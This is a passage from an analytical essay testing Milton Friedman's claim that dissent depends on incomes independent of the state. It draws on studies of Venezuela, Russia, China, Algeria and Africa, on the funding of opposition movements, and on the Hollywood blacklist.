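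Macpherson was right that a government's willingness to allow dissent matters under any system, as Friedman's example of Fascist Italy shows. But Friedman's argument is strongest as a claim about how much willingness each system needs. In a market society, officials mostly have to leave a campaign alone. In his socialist society, officials at the mill, the press, the post office and the hall agency all have to help it, and a timid one can stall it by not answering a letter. A moderately tolerant government might therefore have a lively opposition in a market society and almost none in a socialist one. Friedman's opening assumption of sincere goodwill obscures this advantage of the market society, because it makes the socialist government more tolerant than most governments are.

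### Independent cooperatives and competing public banks

Market socialists would change the society in the thought experiment. They want to end or greatly reduce private ownership of large firms but keep markets, so that firms still compete for customers and workers. Hebenton and O'Neill, in *Freedom, State, and Market*, observe that existing proposals for comprehensive planning offer little practical guidance to movements that want to take state power or build more egalitarian economies, and that markets are unlikely to disappear completely even in the long run. Shiraishi doubts that Macpherson's delegated managers could avoid needing a huge bureaucracy that has its own interests. He prefers a market in which individuals, partners, cooperatives, employees, municipalities and the state all own firms. He cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that free markets disperse economic power and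 have no essential tie to private ownership of the means of production.

Suppose the campaigner for capitalism lives in such a society. A cooperative that dismisses its bookkeeper for political reasons does not decide whether another cooperative will hire them. A cooperative publisher depends on sales, so it has the same reason as a private one to print a book its members dislike. A paper mill owned by its workers loses money whenever it turns away a customer. Such an economy meets the first and fifth premises about as well as capitalism does, if the firms are truly independent and new ones can open freely.

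Start-up money would be harder to get, because this society would have few large fortunes. Some market socialists, among them the philosopher David Schweickart, propose that public banks supply investment money to self-managed firms. If several such banks competed for good borrowers, a dissident newspaper that expected to sell well could try one after another. The banks could then replace the profit-seeking publisher in Friedman's argument, but not the patron. Engels supported Marx without expecting a profit, and a bank that has to answer for its losses could not do the same. A sympathetic cooperative could give away some of its surplus, though it would probably need its members' agreement, while Engels could decide alone.

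Friedman came close to accepting the principle behind this answer. He told the symposium that what matters is pluralism and competition, and that a world of small, dispersed governments could in principle produce the same results as private enterprise, even if those governments owned all the means of production. Their citizens could move from one to another. But the public banks would all belong to the same government. If a single minister can appoint every bank's directors, a newspaper that one bank refuses for political reasons can expect the others to refuse it too. The banks would need directors whom the minister could not remove at will and funding he could not cut off, much as Hamilton wanted judges to have salaries that Congress could not reduce.

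## Whether depending on the state for income deters opposition

Friedman supposed, for the sake of argument, that a socialist government would keep its critics on the payroll, and then considered how they would get paper and meeting halls. Few governments have promised to keep employing their critics. If depending on the state for income deters opposition, people whose income depends on officials should oppose them less often than similar people who earn a living elsewhere. Researchers have looked for this difference mostly in countries that held elections and allowed some opposition, but where officials still had many ways to punish it.

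In *Capitalism, Democracy, and Economic Autonomy*, the opening chapter of a book on Russia and Kyrgyzstan, Kelly McMann (2006) defines *economic autonomy* as the ability to earn a living independently of the state. McMann interviewed a school director who had founded a local branch of a political party after Soviet communism ended in 1991. Provincial authorities fired him three times between 1991 and 1997. Other members had similar trouble at work, and the branch shrank from 100 members to 12. His wife asked him to stay out of politics so that he could feed the family. He could not find a job outside the control of local officials, and he and the other leaders eventually dissolved the branch, although the party was thriving in other regions.

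The wider study compared two provinces in each country, Samara and Ulyanovsk in Russia and Osh and Naryn in Kyrgyzstan, and drew on two surveys and 252 in-depth interviews. Democratic politics developed further where people had several ways to earn an income. Where they had few, officials could discourage activists by threatening their jobs, and could repeatedly send inspectors to a private business, so even shopkeepers who owned their property were within the government's reach.

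Comparing provinces of the same country rules out differences in national law. But a governor who lets private business grow may also tolerate critics, and four provinces are too few to separate the two effects. The interviews help because activists said they had quit to protect their livelihoods. These accounts still need some caution, since feeding one's family is a more respectable reason for leaving politics than losing interest.

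### What a signature cost in Venezuela

Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, opponents of President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela organized three petitions for a vote to remove him, and 4.7 million people signed at least one. A billboard in Caracas warned voters, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." A pro-government legislator posted the signers' names online. In 2004, the names from the third petition went into a computer program called Maisanta, and anyone who typed in an identity card number could see whether its holder had signed. Chávez won the recall vote that August, and the program then spread through government offices.

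Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the same lists to find out what happened to the signers. They matched names to official household surveys by birth date, sex and neighborhood, for a sample of 145,937 people. From 1997 to 2004, the gap between signers and non-signers in pay and employment hardly changed. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to those of non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The journal version (2011) reports the same fall in earnings and a 1.3-point fall in employment.

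There are good reasons to think the program caused the losses. Earnings fell by 7 to 9 percent among people who signed the third petition, but there was no measurable loss among those who signed only the first two and so were not listed in the program as opponents. Non-signers with as much schooling, or in the same occupations and industries, had no similar drop, so the losses did not simply reflect a downturn for the kind of people who signed. Signers also lost about a tenth of their public-sector jobs and moved into informal work, which usually pays less and is less secure.

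Signers had already begun to move into informal work in 2003 and 2004, before the program spread. Some officials may have begun using the names early, since the first ones went online in January 2003, but other causes may also have contributed. Hsieh and colleagues also surveyed 1,248 Venezuelans in 2008 about their reasons for changing jobs. Thirteen percent had changed jobs since 2002, and about a tenth of those cited politics, or only about 17 people.

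An average loss of 5 percent could mean that every signer lost 5 percent of their pay or that one in ten lost half of it. The second would frighten people much more, and the movement out of public jobs suggests that the losses were uneven. Still, most signers who lost a job evidently found another, though a worse one. This is much less severe than the slow starvation Trotsky described, and the obvious explanation is that Venezuela had many other employers.

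The study by Hsieh and colleagues measures punishment rather than deterrence. In its model, voters sign if their dislike of Chávez outweighs the punishment they expect, so the signers are the people whom the threats failed to stop. The data cannot distinguish people who wanted to sign but were deterred from those who were content with Chávez.

In October 2003, Chávez warned on television that anyone who signed the third petition to recall him would have to leave their name, identity card number and fingerprint. Within two months, nearly 3.5 million people signed it, compared with 2.8 million for the second petition. When the electoral council questioned 1.2 million of the new signatures, more than half of those signers came back to confirm them. Far more people might have signed without the threats, but nobody knows.

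It is also unclear whether public employees held back from signing. In a simple comparison from before the petitions, signers were about 2 percentage points more likely than non-signers to have a public job. In a regression that treats signers of pro-Chávez petitions separately, the signers were about 1 point less likely to have one. A proper test of deterrence would need another petition after 2005, to see whether the people who had been punished, and colleagues who had seen it happen, signed again.

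### Who stayed away from the Moscow protests

To measure deterrence, a researcher has to find out who is missing from the protests. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, tried to do this for the demonstrations that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. An ordinary national survey contains very few protesters, so Rosenfeld borrowed the *case-control* method from epidemiology, in which doctors studying a rare disease compare patients with a sample of the general population.

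The study compared demonstrators with respondents to a 2009 survey of 33,997 Russians. Interviewers from the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, moved through the crowds at two demonstrations, in September 2012 and January 2013, and stopped people at fixed intervals. They interviewed 1,130 people and asked whether they worked for the state. A few of the 2009 survey respondents might also have protested, so the model estimates how many did and corrects for it.

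In the appendix to the same article, Rosenfeld divides each group's share of the protesters by its share of Moscow's population. A value of 1 means the group turned out in proportion to its size. "Middle class" here refers to education and occupation, not income.

| Muscovites | Employed by the state | Not employed by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Middle class | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| Everyone else | 0.19 | 0.76 |

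State-employed professionals protested at a slightly higher rate than their numbers would suggest, but other professionals protested at almost twice their rate. Rosenfeld's estimates, which control for sex, age and political ideology, imply that a state job lowered the odds of protesting by about 40 percent in the middle class and by about three quarters among everyone else. Rosenfeld calculates that another 90,000 people would have protested if state-employed professionals had turned out at the same rate as those in the private sector.

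Among middle-class state employees in Russia, the youngest, who had the fewest alternatives, were the least likely to protest. Those at or near retirement age, with a pension to fall back on, were the most likely. Russian pensions also come from the state, so the source of income would not explain this difference. But retirees no longer have a manager who can threaten to withhold next month's pay. Crown pensions held "during pleasure" had worried Blackstone's Parliament, apparently because the Crown could similarly threaten to withdraw them. The Russian evidence is only suggestive, because the groups are small and older people may be bolder for other reasons, such as having grown children.

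The line between state and private employees is also blurry. The Carnegie Endowment's *How the Moscow Protests Reveal a Schism in Russia's Middle Class* (2019) counts as state dependents officials, the staff of state banks and corporations, and the staff of private firms that depend entirely on official connections. It reports that income from entrepreneurial activity fell from 15.2 percent of Russians' income in 2000 to 7.5 percent in 2018. If studies that compare the two groups class some people who depend on officials as private employees, they underestimate the effect of dependence.

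### Fear, loyalty and self-selection

State employees who don't protest may be afraid of losing their jobs. They may also have come to support the government that pays them, or they may have chosen state jobs because they were already loyal or cautious. The thesis holds only if fear of reprisal is at least part of the explanation. If self-selection explained everything, moving state employees into private firms would produce no new dissidents.

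Loyalty fits the thesis less well than fear does. Even without affection for the present government, an employee whose post exists only under it has a reason to keep it, whether or not critics are punished. Making the job secure would free an employee who fears punishment to dissent, but it might not affect one who is satisfied. It is debatable whether such loyalty is a loss of freedom. A person who has honestly changed their mind is not suppressing an opinion, but a government that can change minds by handing out posts has a great advantage over its opponents.

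The evidence against self-selection is fairly good. Barnes (2024), reviewing Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class*, describes two tests. In a survey of Russian undergraduates, those who planned to work for the state supported democracy as much as those who planned to work in the private sector. In a Ukrainian survey of the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007, middle-class respondents' support for democracy fell after they took state jobs, not before.

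A third test had mixed results. If democrats avoid working for autocrats, state employees who joined under President Yeltsin, when Russia was at least officially becoming more democratic, should protest more than those who joined under Putin. Rosenfeld estimates that they did, but only slightly (0.87 against 0.79 on the scale used above), and that they were still underrepresented among protesters. The surveys did not record when people joined, so the estimates are based on the assumption that everyone had joined by the age of 25.

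The Ukrainian result also suggests that state jobs change opinions as well as behavior. In *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, Rosenfeld (2020) used employment histories from 27 post-communist countries and found that, under autocracy, a state-sector career reduces support for democracy, especially among professionals. Rosenfeld tested whether respondents were hiding their views from interviewers out of fear and rejected that explanation.

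Fear seems to deter protest more than loyalty does. The gap in Moscow remained after Rosenfeld controlled for ideology, and the prospect of a pension should not affect people who stay at home out of conviction. The Conversation's *Backing Putin* (2019) also reports that Russian state and private workers held similar views on many subjects. For example, 68 percent of state workers and 69 percent of private workers wanted a stronger state role in the economy and politics. More state workers trusted the president (73 percent, against 64 percent of private workers), so loyalty probably explains part of the gap in protest too.

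### Welfare payments as a way of watching people

Governments can also make people dependent on purpose. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan studied Dibao, China's main cash benefit for the poor. Officially, it goes to any household with an income below a local minimum. Pan found that officials under pressure to keep order also gave it to people they considered likely to cause trouble, such as former prisoners and persistent petitioners. This "repressive assistance", as Pan calls it, gave neighborhood officials a reason to visit these recipients regularly and gave the recipients something to lose.

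In Pan's account, officials gain power over potential opponents by first paying them, whereas defenders of the thesis usually picture a government that withholds income from its opponents. The written eligibility rule offered little protection, because the officials who decided who qualified also had to keep order.

Pan argues that the policy also caused new complaints and conflict, because poor people who saw the money go to others thought the system unfair. In a related experiment, published in 2016 as *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Jidong Chen, Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with Dibao to 2,103 Chinese county governments. Officials were more likely to answer when the writer hinted at collective action. So people who depend on a government can sometimes gain by threatening it, at least while they are asking for a benefit. The experiment did not test how officials would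 respond to a campaign to replace the government.

### When state employees protest anyway

Evidence from Algeria weighs heavily against the view that state jobs discourage opposition. Huge protests followed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's announcement in February 2019 that he would run for a fifth term. *An Autocratic Middle Class* (2026), Ketchley's talk on research with two colleagues at Oxford, used a 2020 survey of roughly 1,500 Algerians, more than a quarter of whom said they had joined the protests. Graduates with state jobs were about 20 percent more likely to have protested than graduates in the private sector. According to Ketchley, Rosenfeld had singled out Algeria as a country where dependence on the state should deter protest.

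In the survey, most of the graduates who had marched named Bouteflika's candidacy or the lack of a democratic transfer of power as the most important reason for the protests. Hardly any named wages or the cost of living, so they were not simply asking their employer for more money.

Ketchley explains the result through attitudes to risk. Across the region, state-employed graduates are more cautious than private-sector ones. Students who hope for state jobs are no more cautious than other students, which suggests that the job makes people cautious, though the state may also pick cautious applicants. Cautious people avoid routine protests, as state-employed graduates in Algeria apparently did in the years before 2016, but a serious enough outrage can make them act.

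By chance, another survey was under way when Bouteflika made his announcement. Nationwide protests had not yet begun, but state-employed graduates interviewed after the announcement were more likely than those interviewed before it to say that democracy is always preferable. The answers of private-sector graduates, who already favored democracy more, changed little. The survey lasted less than three weeks and included few state-employed graduates, so the size of the change is uncertain.

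A simpler explanation is that people are safer in large crowds. Suppose a government can dismiss at most 1,000 employees before its offices stop working. If 2,000 of them march, each has at most a one in two chance of losing their job. If 200,000 march, the chance is at most one in two hundred. Dependence on the state is therefore a much greater obstacle to starting a movement than to joining one that is already large. McMann similarly accepted that sympathy with one's social class may be enough to bring a person to a single street protest, but argued that people weigh their own economic risks before they commit to politics for years, which was the decision the school director faced.

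The Algerian figures may overstate participation in the protests, because people answered in 2020, after Bouteflika had resigned, when claiming to have marched was safe and perhaps admired. The government had also used relatively little force in the first months. Even so, the figures show that some people on state salaries do join open opposition. They do not refute the strong version of the thesis for the movement as a whole, because many of the other marchers had private incomes.

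Employees who are hard to replace have a further protection, though it lasts only as long as the government needs their work. In December 2007, thousands of Egyptian property tax collectors, who worked for local authorities, held a sit-in in Cairo and won a large raise. The state paid their wages but needed them to collect revenue. They later founded the country's first independent trade union in half a century. Although a strike over pay is not dissent in itself, the independent union challenged a government that had controlled organized labor since the 1950s.

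### Jobs that critics can keep

Laws can stop employers from dismissing people at will, and such laws make some state employees safer from dismissal than most private ones. In the nineteenth-century United States, federal employees commonly owed their jobs to the winning party and had to give it part of their pay. The Pendleton Act of 1883 made it illegal to dismiss employees for refusing to contribute, though at first it covered only about a tenth of them. In 1912, Congress limited dismissals in the protected service to those that would make the service more efficient.

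The courts later protected criticism as well. An Illinois school board fired a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing a letter to a newspaper that criticized how the board raised and spent money. In 1968, the Supreme Court ruled that the dismissal violated his right to free speech. Pickering had criticized the body that paid him, which is the situation that worried Friedman. University tenure offers similar protection, so a tenured professor at a state university can attack the government with less risk than a shop assistant whose employer dislikes politics.

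Civil servants' job security often comes with limits on their political activity. The Hatch Act of 1939 barred most federal employees from taking an active part in party campaigns, and Congress did not loosen the ban until 1993. A clerk could keep the job whatever opinions they held but could lose it for organizing for the opposition, so job security protected only some forms of dissent. The ban had a reasonable purpose, because it also stopped superiors from making their staff campaign for the party in power.

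In the 27-country study, Rosenfeld found that state careers reduce support for democracy in autocracies, but this does not show that laws protecting state employees' jobs make dissent easier. A state employee who supports democracy in a democracy is supporting the employer's own system, which takes no courage. A better test would compare employees with and without job security under the same government. The closest comparison here is between Russians near retirement and their younger colleagues.

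Legal protection also depends on someone outside the government being able to enforce it. In January 2016, more than a thousand Turkish academics signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas. Many worked at state universities and had strong legal job security. After a failed coup that July, the government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including hundreds of the academics who had signed. The decrees barred them from public employment for life and canceled their passports, so they could not easily seek university jobs abroad.

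## Who pays for opposition movements

Employees with strong legal protection can go to an opposition meeting without risking their salaries, but somebody still has to pay for the meeting hall. Friedman wrote in his 1961 essay that radical movements in capitalist societies have "never been financed by small amounts from many people", and he thought that in practice the money had always come from rich sympathizers. He named Engels, as well as Anita McCormick Blaine, Frederick Vanderbilt Field and Corliss Lamont, three Americans from wealthy families who gave money to left-wing causes.

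His claim implies that an opposition needs some rich backers even in a society where everyone has a secure income. If it is wrong, small contributions from enough of a government's opponents could sustain one.

### Outside donors and disruption

Most American sociologists once explained protest movements by the grievances of the people who joined them. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, assumed that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that the money and labor available to organize it vary. Retired Americans, for example, formed groups to lobby for Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly, only after the bill was before Congress. The AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, had created the lobbying group that organized them.

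McCarthy and Zald's theory leads to a conclusion close to Friedman's. People pay for food and rent before they give to causes, so movements depend on spare time and money. Poor people have little money to spare, and rich people, who have the most, are the least likely to be unhappy with their own circumstances. McCarthy and Zald therefore expected movements on behalf of poor people to rely heavily on "conscience constituents", supporters who would gain nothing personally if the movement won. They acknowledged that they had drawn mostly on American organizations of the left, and they offered their hypotheses as illustrations of a partial theory.

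The civil rights movement is a difficult case for the view that opposition movements need outside money to start. When black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's buses in December 1955, their churches provided leaders, meeting places and weekly collections that helped pay for a car pool. Large gifts from elsewhere came only after the boycott was national news. In a study of the wider movement, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) found that foundations mostly reacted to black protest rather than starting it. In an earlier review, *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) had argued that a group's ability to mobilize depends most on how well it is organized.

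Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people win concessions by mass defiance, such as strikes, sit-ins and riots, and that organizers who build formal membership organizations waste the short periods when defiance is possible. They thought outside money made this worse, because elites support such organizations only while unrest worries them. Piven and Cloward had helped plan the National Welfare Rights Organization, which relied on churches, foundations and a federal contract, and went bankrupt in 1975 after the unrest of the 1960s had faded.

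Piven and Cloward's evidence that disruption brings results is open to challenge. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine *Dissent*, notes that many of the cities that paid the most relief to the poor in the 1930s, such as Rochester and Buffalo, do not appear in their account of protest. Even if they are right about relief, their argument covers only part of dissent. Stopping work or blocking an office costs little and can force a government to pay out money. Persuading a country to adopt a different economic system takes years of publishing and meetings, which cost much more. Disruption also reduces only the need for campaign funds, since strikers still need something to live on.

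### Movements that their members paid for

The German Social Democratic Party is the clearest counterexample to Friedman's claim that radical movements have never been financed by small contributions from many people. Its program called for common ownership of the means of production. It won over a third of the vote in the 1912 election, and by 1914 it had more than a million dues-paying members and about ninety daily newspapers. Members of the German parliament received no salary until 1906, so the party had to support many of its deputies.

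Germany's Social Democratic Party had wealthy patrons in its early years. Ferdinand Lassalle, who founded one of its two parent parties in 1863, had an annuity from Countess Sophie von Hatzfeldt, whose divorce case he had fought for years. After Bismarck banned socialist organizations and newspapers in 1878, Karl Höchberg, who had inherited a fortune, subsidized socialist publications. Yet the party tripled its vote between 1878 and 1890, while the ban was in force, and a few patrons could not have paid for the organization that followed. Friedman's claim that a few wealthy people fund radical movements is therefore false for the mature party, though it has some truth for its early years.

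British trade unions show how a movement can get around Friedman's start-up problem without patrons. Many early unions offered members sickness and funeral benefits, so workers had a reason to pay dues even if they had no interest in politics. The unions had been collecting dues for decades by 1900, when they and small socialist societies founded what became the Labour Party.

Member funding can be easy for a government or a court to disrupt. In 1909, Britain's highest court ruled that unions could not spend their funds on politics, and Parliament did not reverse this until 1913. Members then paid the political levy unless they opted out. In 1927, a Conservative government required them to opt in instead, and the union membership affiliated to Labour fell by more than a third within a year, although nobody had threatened the workers. Many had presumably been paying because it took effort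 to stop.

The internet has made small gifts much easier to collect. Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, raised 1.5 million dollars on the first day of his 2015–16 presidential campaign, and more than half of the campaign's eventual total came from people who gave 200 dollars or less. He did not need rich backers to begin, but he had been in Congress since 1991 and already had a public salary and a national reputation. An unknown candidate with the same opinions could not have raised that much in a day.

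Small donations also leave a record of donors' names. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny raised much of his money online. After a court declared his Anti-Corruption Foundation extremist in 2021, prosecutors began charging people who had kept sending it small sums. Relying on a few large donors is risky too, because a government has to frighten only those few. The oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky was funding Russian opposition parties when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and other Russian businessmen had good reason to take his arrest as a warning.

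These movements got by without large fortunes, but they don't show that dissent is possible when no one has an income independent of the state. Prussia's state railways did not tolerate Social Democrats on their staff, so most of the party's dues must have come from people who worked for private employers.

### Credit and opposition in Africa

Opposition movements may not be able to rely on their members for money in a country where most people have almost nothing to spare. Many sub-Saharan African governments began to allow competitive elections around 1990, but challengers often split along ethnic lines and lost. Arriola (2013), in *Capital and Opposition in Africa*, attributes this pattern to who controlled the banks.

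An opposition candidate who wants the votes of another ethnic group usually needs an endorsement from one of its politicians. The candidate can offer that politician a ministry after the election, but nobody can enforce the promise once the candidate has won, so the politician wants money in advance. A president can use the treasury, but a challenger has to ask business owners because voters are too poor to give. Business owners depend on bank credit. Many of Africa's first presidents set up what Arriola (2018), in *Financial Institutions*, calls "financial reprisal regimes", in which the government owned banks, steered loans to favored sectors and restricted access to foreign currency. An importer who funded the opposition could then lose the credit the business needed.

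Nobody has reliable records of who funded African parties, so the test has to be indirect. Arriola used the number of commercial banks and the amount of credit to the private sector to measure how independent business was from the state. A chapter of Arriola's book, *Multiethnic Opposition Coalitions in African Elections* (2012), adds how long the president of the chamber of commerce had held the post, on the assumption that an independent chamber changes its leaders more often. The outcome was whether the opposition agreed on a single candidate backed by more than one ethnic group or region before the vote, or before the first round if there were two.

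Arriola reports in *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa* that opposition parties formed multiethnic coalitions in 32 of the 85 national elections they contested between 1990 and 2005. These coalitions accounted for 15 of the 27 changes of government in that period. Nearly half of them therefore won, while the 53 elections without a coalition produced at most 12 changes of government. Coalitions were significantly more likely where there were more banks and more private credit, and these measures predicted coalitions more consistently than electoral rules or ethnic divisions did.

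Kenya and Cameroon show how access to credit can affect whether business funds the opposition. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi won with 36 percent of the vote in 1992 and 40 percent in 1997 because several rivals divided the rest. His government was short of cash and had to accept financial reforms in return for foreign loans, after which business could borrow more freely. In 2002, Mwai Kibaki, who had lost both earlier elections, used money from Kenyan business to pay other politicians for their endorsements, and he defeated Moi's chosen successor. In Cameroon, President Paul Biya had oil revenue and could refuse to reform the banks. Credit to business fell sharply, business stayed loyal to him, and the opposition remained divided. Biya won an eighth term in 2025.

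Weak governments might both lose control of the banks and lose elections, without the first causing the second. Arriola's *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*, as described in a review by Takai (2013), best addresses this worry by tracing the differences in banking to the 1960s. Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, had little to fear from letting people get rich because he belonged to the Kikuyu, who grew crops for export. Cameroon's first president had no such base and kept tight control over credit. The banking systems therefore differed long before multiparty elections. However, Kibaki was also Kikuyu, and the group's wealth might have paid for an opposition campaign under either banking system. Foreign lenders who demanded financial reform in Kenya had also pressed Moi to legalize opposition parties.

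The results concern winning elections more than dissent. Cameroon had opposition parties throughout, and they campaigned but lost. Money also did not make the Kenyan coalition last. Wahman notes that its unity ended soon after its landslide victory.

Adrienne LeBas, in *From Protest to Parties*, ranks the same countries differently, considering Kenya's opposition fragmented and those of Zambia and Zimbabwe relatively strong because of their trade unions. Zambia's unions led the movement that voted out President Kenneth Kaunda in 1991, and many of their members worked in state-owned copper mines. This counts against the view that only private money can support an opposition. Like the Egyptian tax collectors, though, the miners did work that the government could not easily manage without.

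### How Mexico's ruling party lost its advantage

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors held power from 1929 until 2000. Opposition parties were legal and competed in regular elections, though these elections were not fair by democratic standards (Greene 2009, *Dominant Party Advantages and Opposition Party Failure, 1930s–1990s*). In *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, Greene (2010) uses evidence from Mexico and a cross-national comparison to argue that ruling parties like the PRI keep winning while they can spend public resources on politics, and lose once privatization puts those resources out of reach. Poor economic performance and voters' wish for new parties had not been enough to defeat these ruling parties.

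Greene also argues that lack of money kept the opposition small partly by changing who joined it. Without the jobs and favors that the PRI could give its supporters, the other parties had only their ideas to offer, so they attracted people with unusually strong convictions. These people built parties that the average voter found too extreme. As the government sold or closed most of its roughly 1,100 state enterprises after 1982, the PRI had fewer favors to give, and the other parties could recruit more moderate people.

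Privatization did not automatically create independent patrons. In 1993, leaders of Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, invited some thirty of the country's richest businessmen to dinner and asked them for an average of about $25 million each. Several had just bought companies from the government. An electoral reform in 1996 then gave all the main parties generous public funding, so when the opposition won in 2000, much of its money came from the state. The Mexican case is good evidence that a ruling party's control of resources holds back its rivals, but weaker evidence that the rivals needed private money.

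### What patrons do to a movement's aims

Marx and Engels recognized early that patrons could change a movement's aims. In 1879, when the German Social Democrats were planning a newspaper in exile with Höchberg's financial support, Marx and Engels wrote to the party leaders to protest that Höchberg and his associates would turn it away from revolution. Marx was living on Engels's money at the time, but Engels shared his views.

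Megan Ming Francis (2019) calls this problem "movement capture" in *The Price of Civil Rights*, a study of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Garland Fund, a left-wing American foundation. In the 1910s and 1920s, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. Francis uses the two organizations' letters to argue that the fund, whose money the NAACP badly needed, steered it toward fighting school segregation. In 1930, the fund approved $100,000 for a legal campaign, but paid only a fraction of this after the stock market crash. The campaign eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

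The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes this reading. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP, also sat on the fund's board, and Witt thinks black leaders used the fund for their own purposes at least as much as it used them. The letters can support both views, because an applicant who knows what a donor likes will propose it without being asked. Even a grant that produced a great victory may have left the cause members cared about most without funding.

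Patrons can also change a movement by choosing which organizations to fund, even if they influence none of them. Herbert Haines (1984) studied the outside income of seven civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Donations to moderate groups such as the National Urban League rose steeply as other activists became more militant, apparently because white donors wanted to strengthen the moderates. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee lost most of its outside support after it adopted the slogan "Black Power" in 1966.

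African business owners also seem to have benefited from funding the opposition. Arriola's *Financing Africa's democratic opposition* (2014) reports that taxes and trade procedures became less burdensome for companies after opposition coalitions formed, even where the coalitions lost. Arriola leaves open whether poor voters gained anything. If patrons expect a return, a radical who wants to abolish large fortunes will find fewer patrons than a dissident who wants lower taxes.

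### Money from abroad

Foreign donors can support a movement that nobody at home dares to fund, as Western governments and foundations did with dissidents in the Soviet bloc. The movement's own government cannot seize a foreign foundation's endowment, but it can punish people who accept the foundation's grants.

In 2009, Ethiopia barred organizations from working on human rights if they received more than a tenth of their income from abroad. This came close to testing whether local donors could replace foreign ones. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash (2015) found in *Who Survived?* that most local human rights groups disappeared, and that the survivors changed how they described themselves or moved to other work. Ethiopia was poor and its government repressive, so local supporters had little money and good reason not to donate.

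Russia's "foreign agent" law of 2012 at first covered organizations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. Since 2022, the authorities have been able to apply the label to anyone they consider under foreign influence, even without any payment. In 2024, Russia banned companies from advertising with people and outlets with the label, which cut off their domestic advertising income as well. Georgia passed a foreign influence law in 2024, and in 2025 it began to require government approval for foreign grants. Defenders of such laws often cite the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, but it applies to people who act at the direction or request of a foreign principal, and receiving a grant is not enough to bring someone under it.

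These governments have a reasonable argument as well as a self-serving one. Voters may want to know if a foreign state is paying for a campaign, and most democracies forbid foreign donations to parties. Disclosure would meet that concern. Requiring officials to approve each grant goes much further, because it lets the government choose which of its critics receive money.

Foreign donors can also stop paying. In January 2025, the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by March it had canceled 83 percent of the programs of USAID, the main US aid agency. According to Reporters Without Borders, USAID had supported 707 independent news outlets in 2023. CubaNet and Diario de Cuba, two news sites run by Cuban exiles, were soon asking readers for donations. The administration also withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds but a private board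 governs. The endowment stopped paying many of its grantees and put most of its staff on leave. It sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered the administration to stop withholding the money. By then some recipients had gone months without payment.

Other donors replaced only part of the lost funding. When the US government tried to end funding for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which broadcasts to Russia, Belarus and other countries with little press freedom, the European Union offered 5.5 million euros in emergency support. The broadcaster's annual budget was about 140 million dollars.

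## How employers, banks and boycotts punish dissent in market societies

Private employers, banks and shops can also punish people for their politics. If private ownership were enough to protect dissent, these businesses would rarely be able to exclude anyone, because another owner would want the dissenter's labor or money. Friedman thought the Hollywood blacklist failed for this reason.

### The Hollywood blacklist

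In October 1947, the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged communist influence, questioned people in the film industry about their politics. Ten of them, mostly screenwriters, refused to answer. The studios stopped hiring them, and later many others. In 1957, an Academy Award went to a writer named Robert Rich, who never came forward. In January 1959, it came out that Rich was a pseudonym for Dalton Trumbo, one of the ten. The film's producer, Frank King, said he owed it to his stockholders to buy the best script he could. According to the *Time* story that Friedman quotes, blacklisted writers were by then working on at least 15 percent of Hollywood films.

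Friedman called the Hollywood blacklist "a thoroughly unfree act that destroys freedom", but said it hadn't worked because the market made it costly. Studios that honored it went without some of the best writers, whom other studios could hire for less money by breaking the ban. He doubted that the Hollywood Ten would have found work if the government had owned the studios, or at the BBC. Some evidence supports him. The British security service secretly vetted BBC staff for decades, while the commercial British television series *The Adventures of Robin Hood* hired blacklisted Americans under false names.

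The Hollywood blacklist did partly work. Historians usually put the number of blacklisted people at around 300. Dalton Trumbo's name did not return to the screen until 1960, thirteen years after the hearings. Ring Lardner Jr., another of the Hollywood Ten, waited until 1965, and the director Abraham Polonsky made no film between 1948 and 1969. Writers could secretly sell scripts under other names, but this market was of little use to actors and directors, who could not hide behind a pseudonym. It also paid badly. Trumbo had earned up to $75,000 for a script before the blacklist and got $3,750 for *Gun Crazy*. Writers cheated by a producer could hardly sue over a script that officially belonged to someone else.

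Congress had a large part in the blacklist. During the hearings, the studios' spokesman, Eric Johnston, promised never to be party to one. In late November, the House voted to cite the ten for contempt. That same week, the heads of the studios met in a New York hotel and agreed to dismiss the ten and not to knowingly employ any communist, though no law required this. When the committee resumed its hearings in 1951, witnesses could save their careers by naming others, which gave the studios more people to avoid. Private groups added to the pressure. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, sent the studios a list of about 300 people, and a supermarket owner in Syracuse, New York, threatened companies that sponsored programs with suspect performers.

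Blacklisting also hurt people whom nobody had accused. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao (2010) found that artists who had merely worked with someone later blacklisted had more trouble getting work.

Competition between the studios weakened the Hollywood blacklist, as Friedman argued, but it took more than a decade and helped writers far more than anyone else.

### The Yazoo City petition

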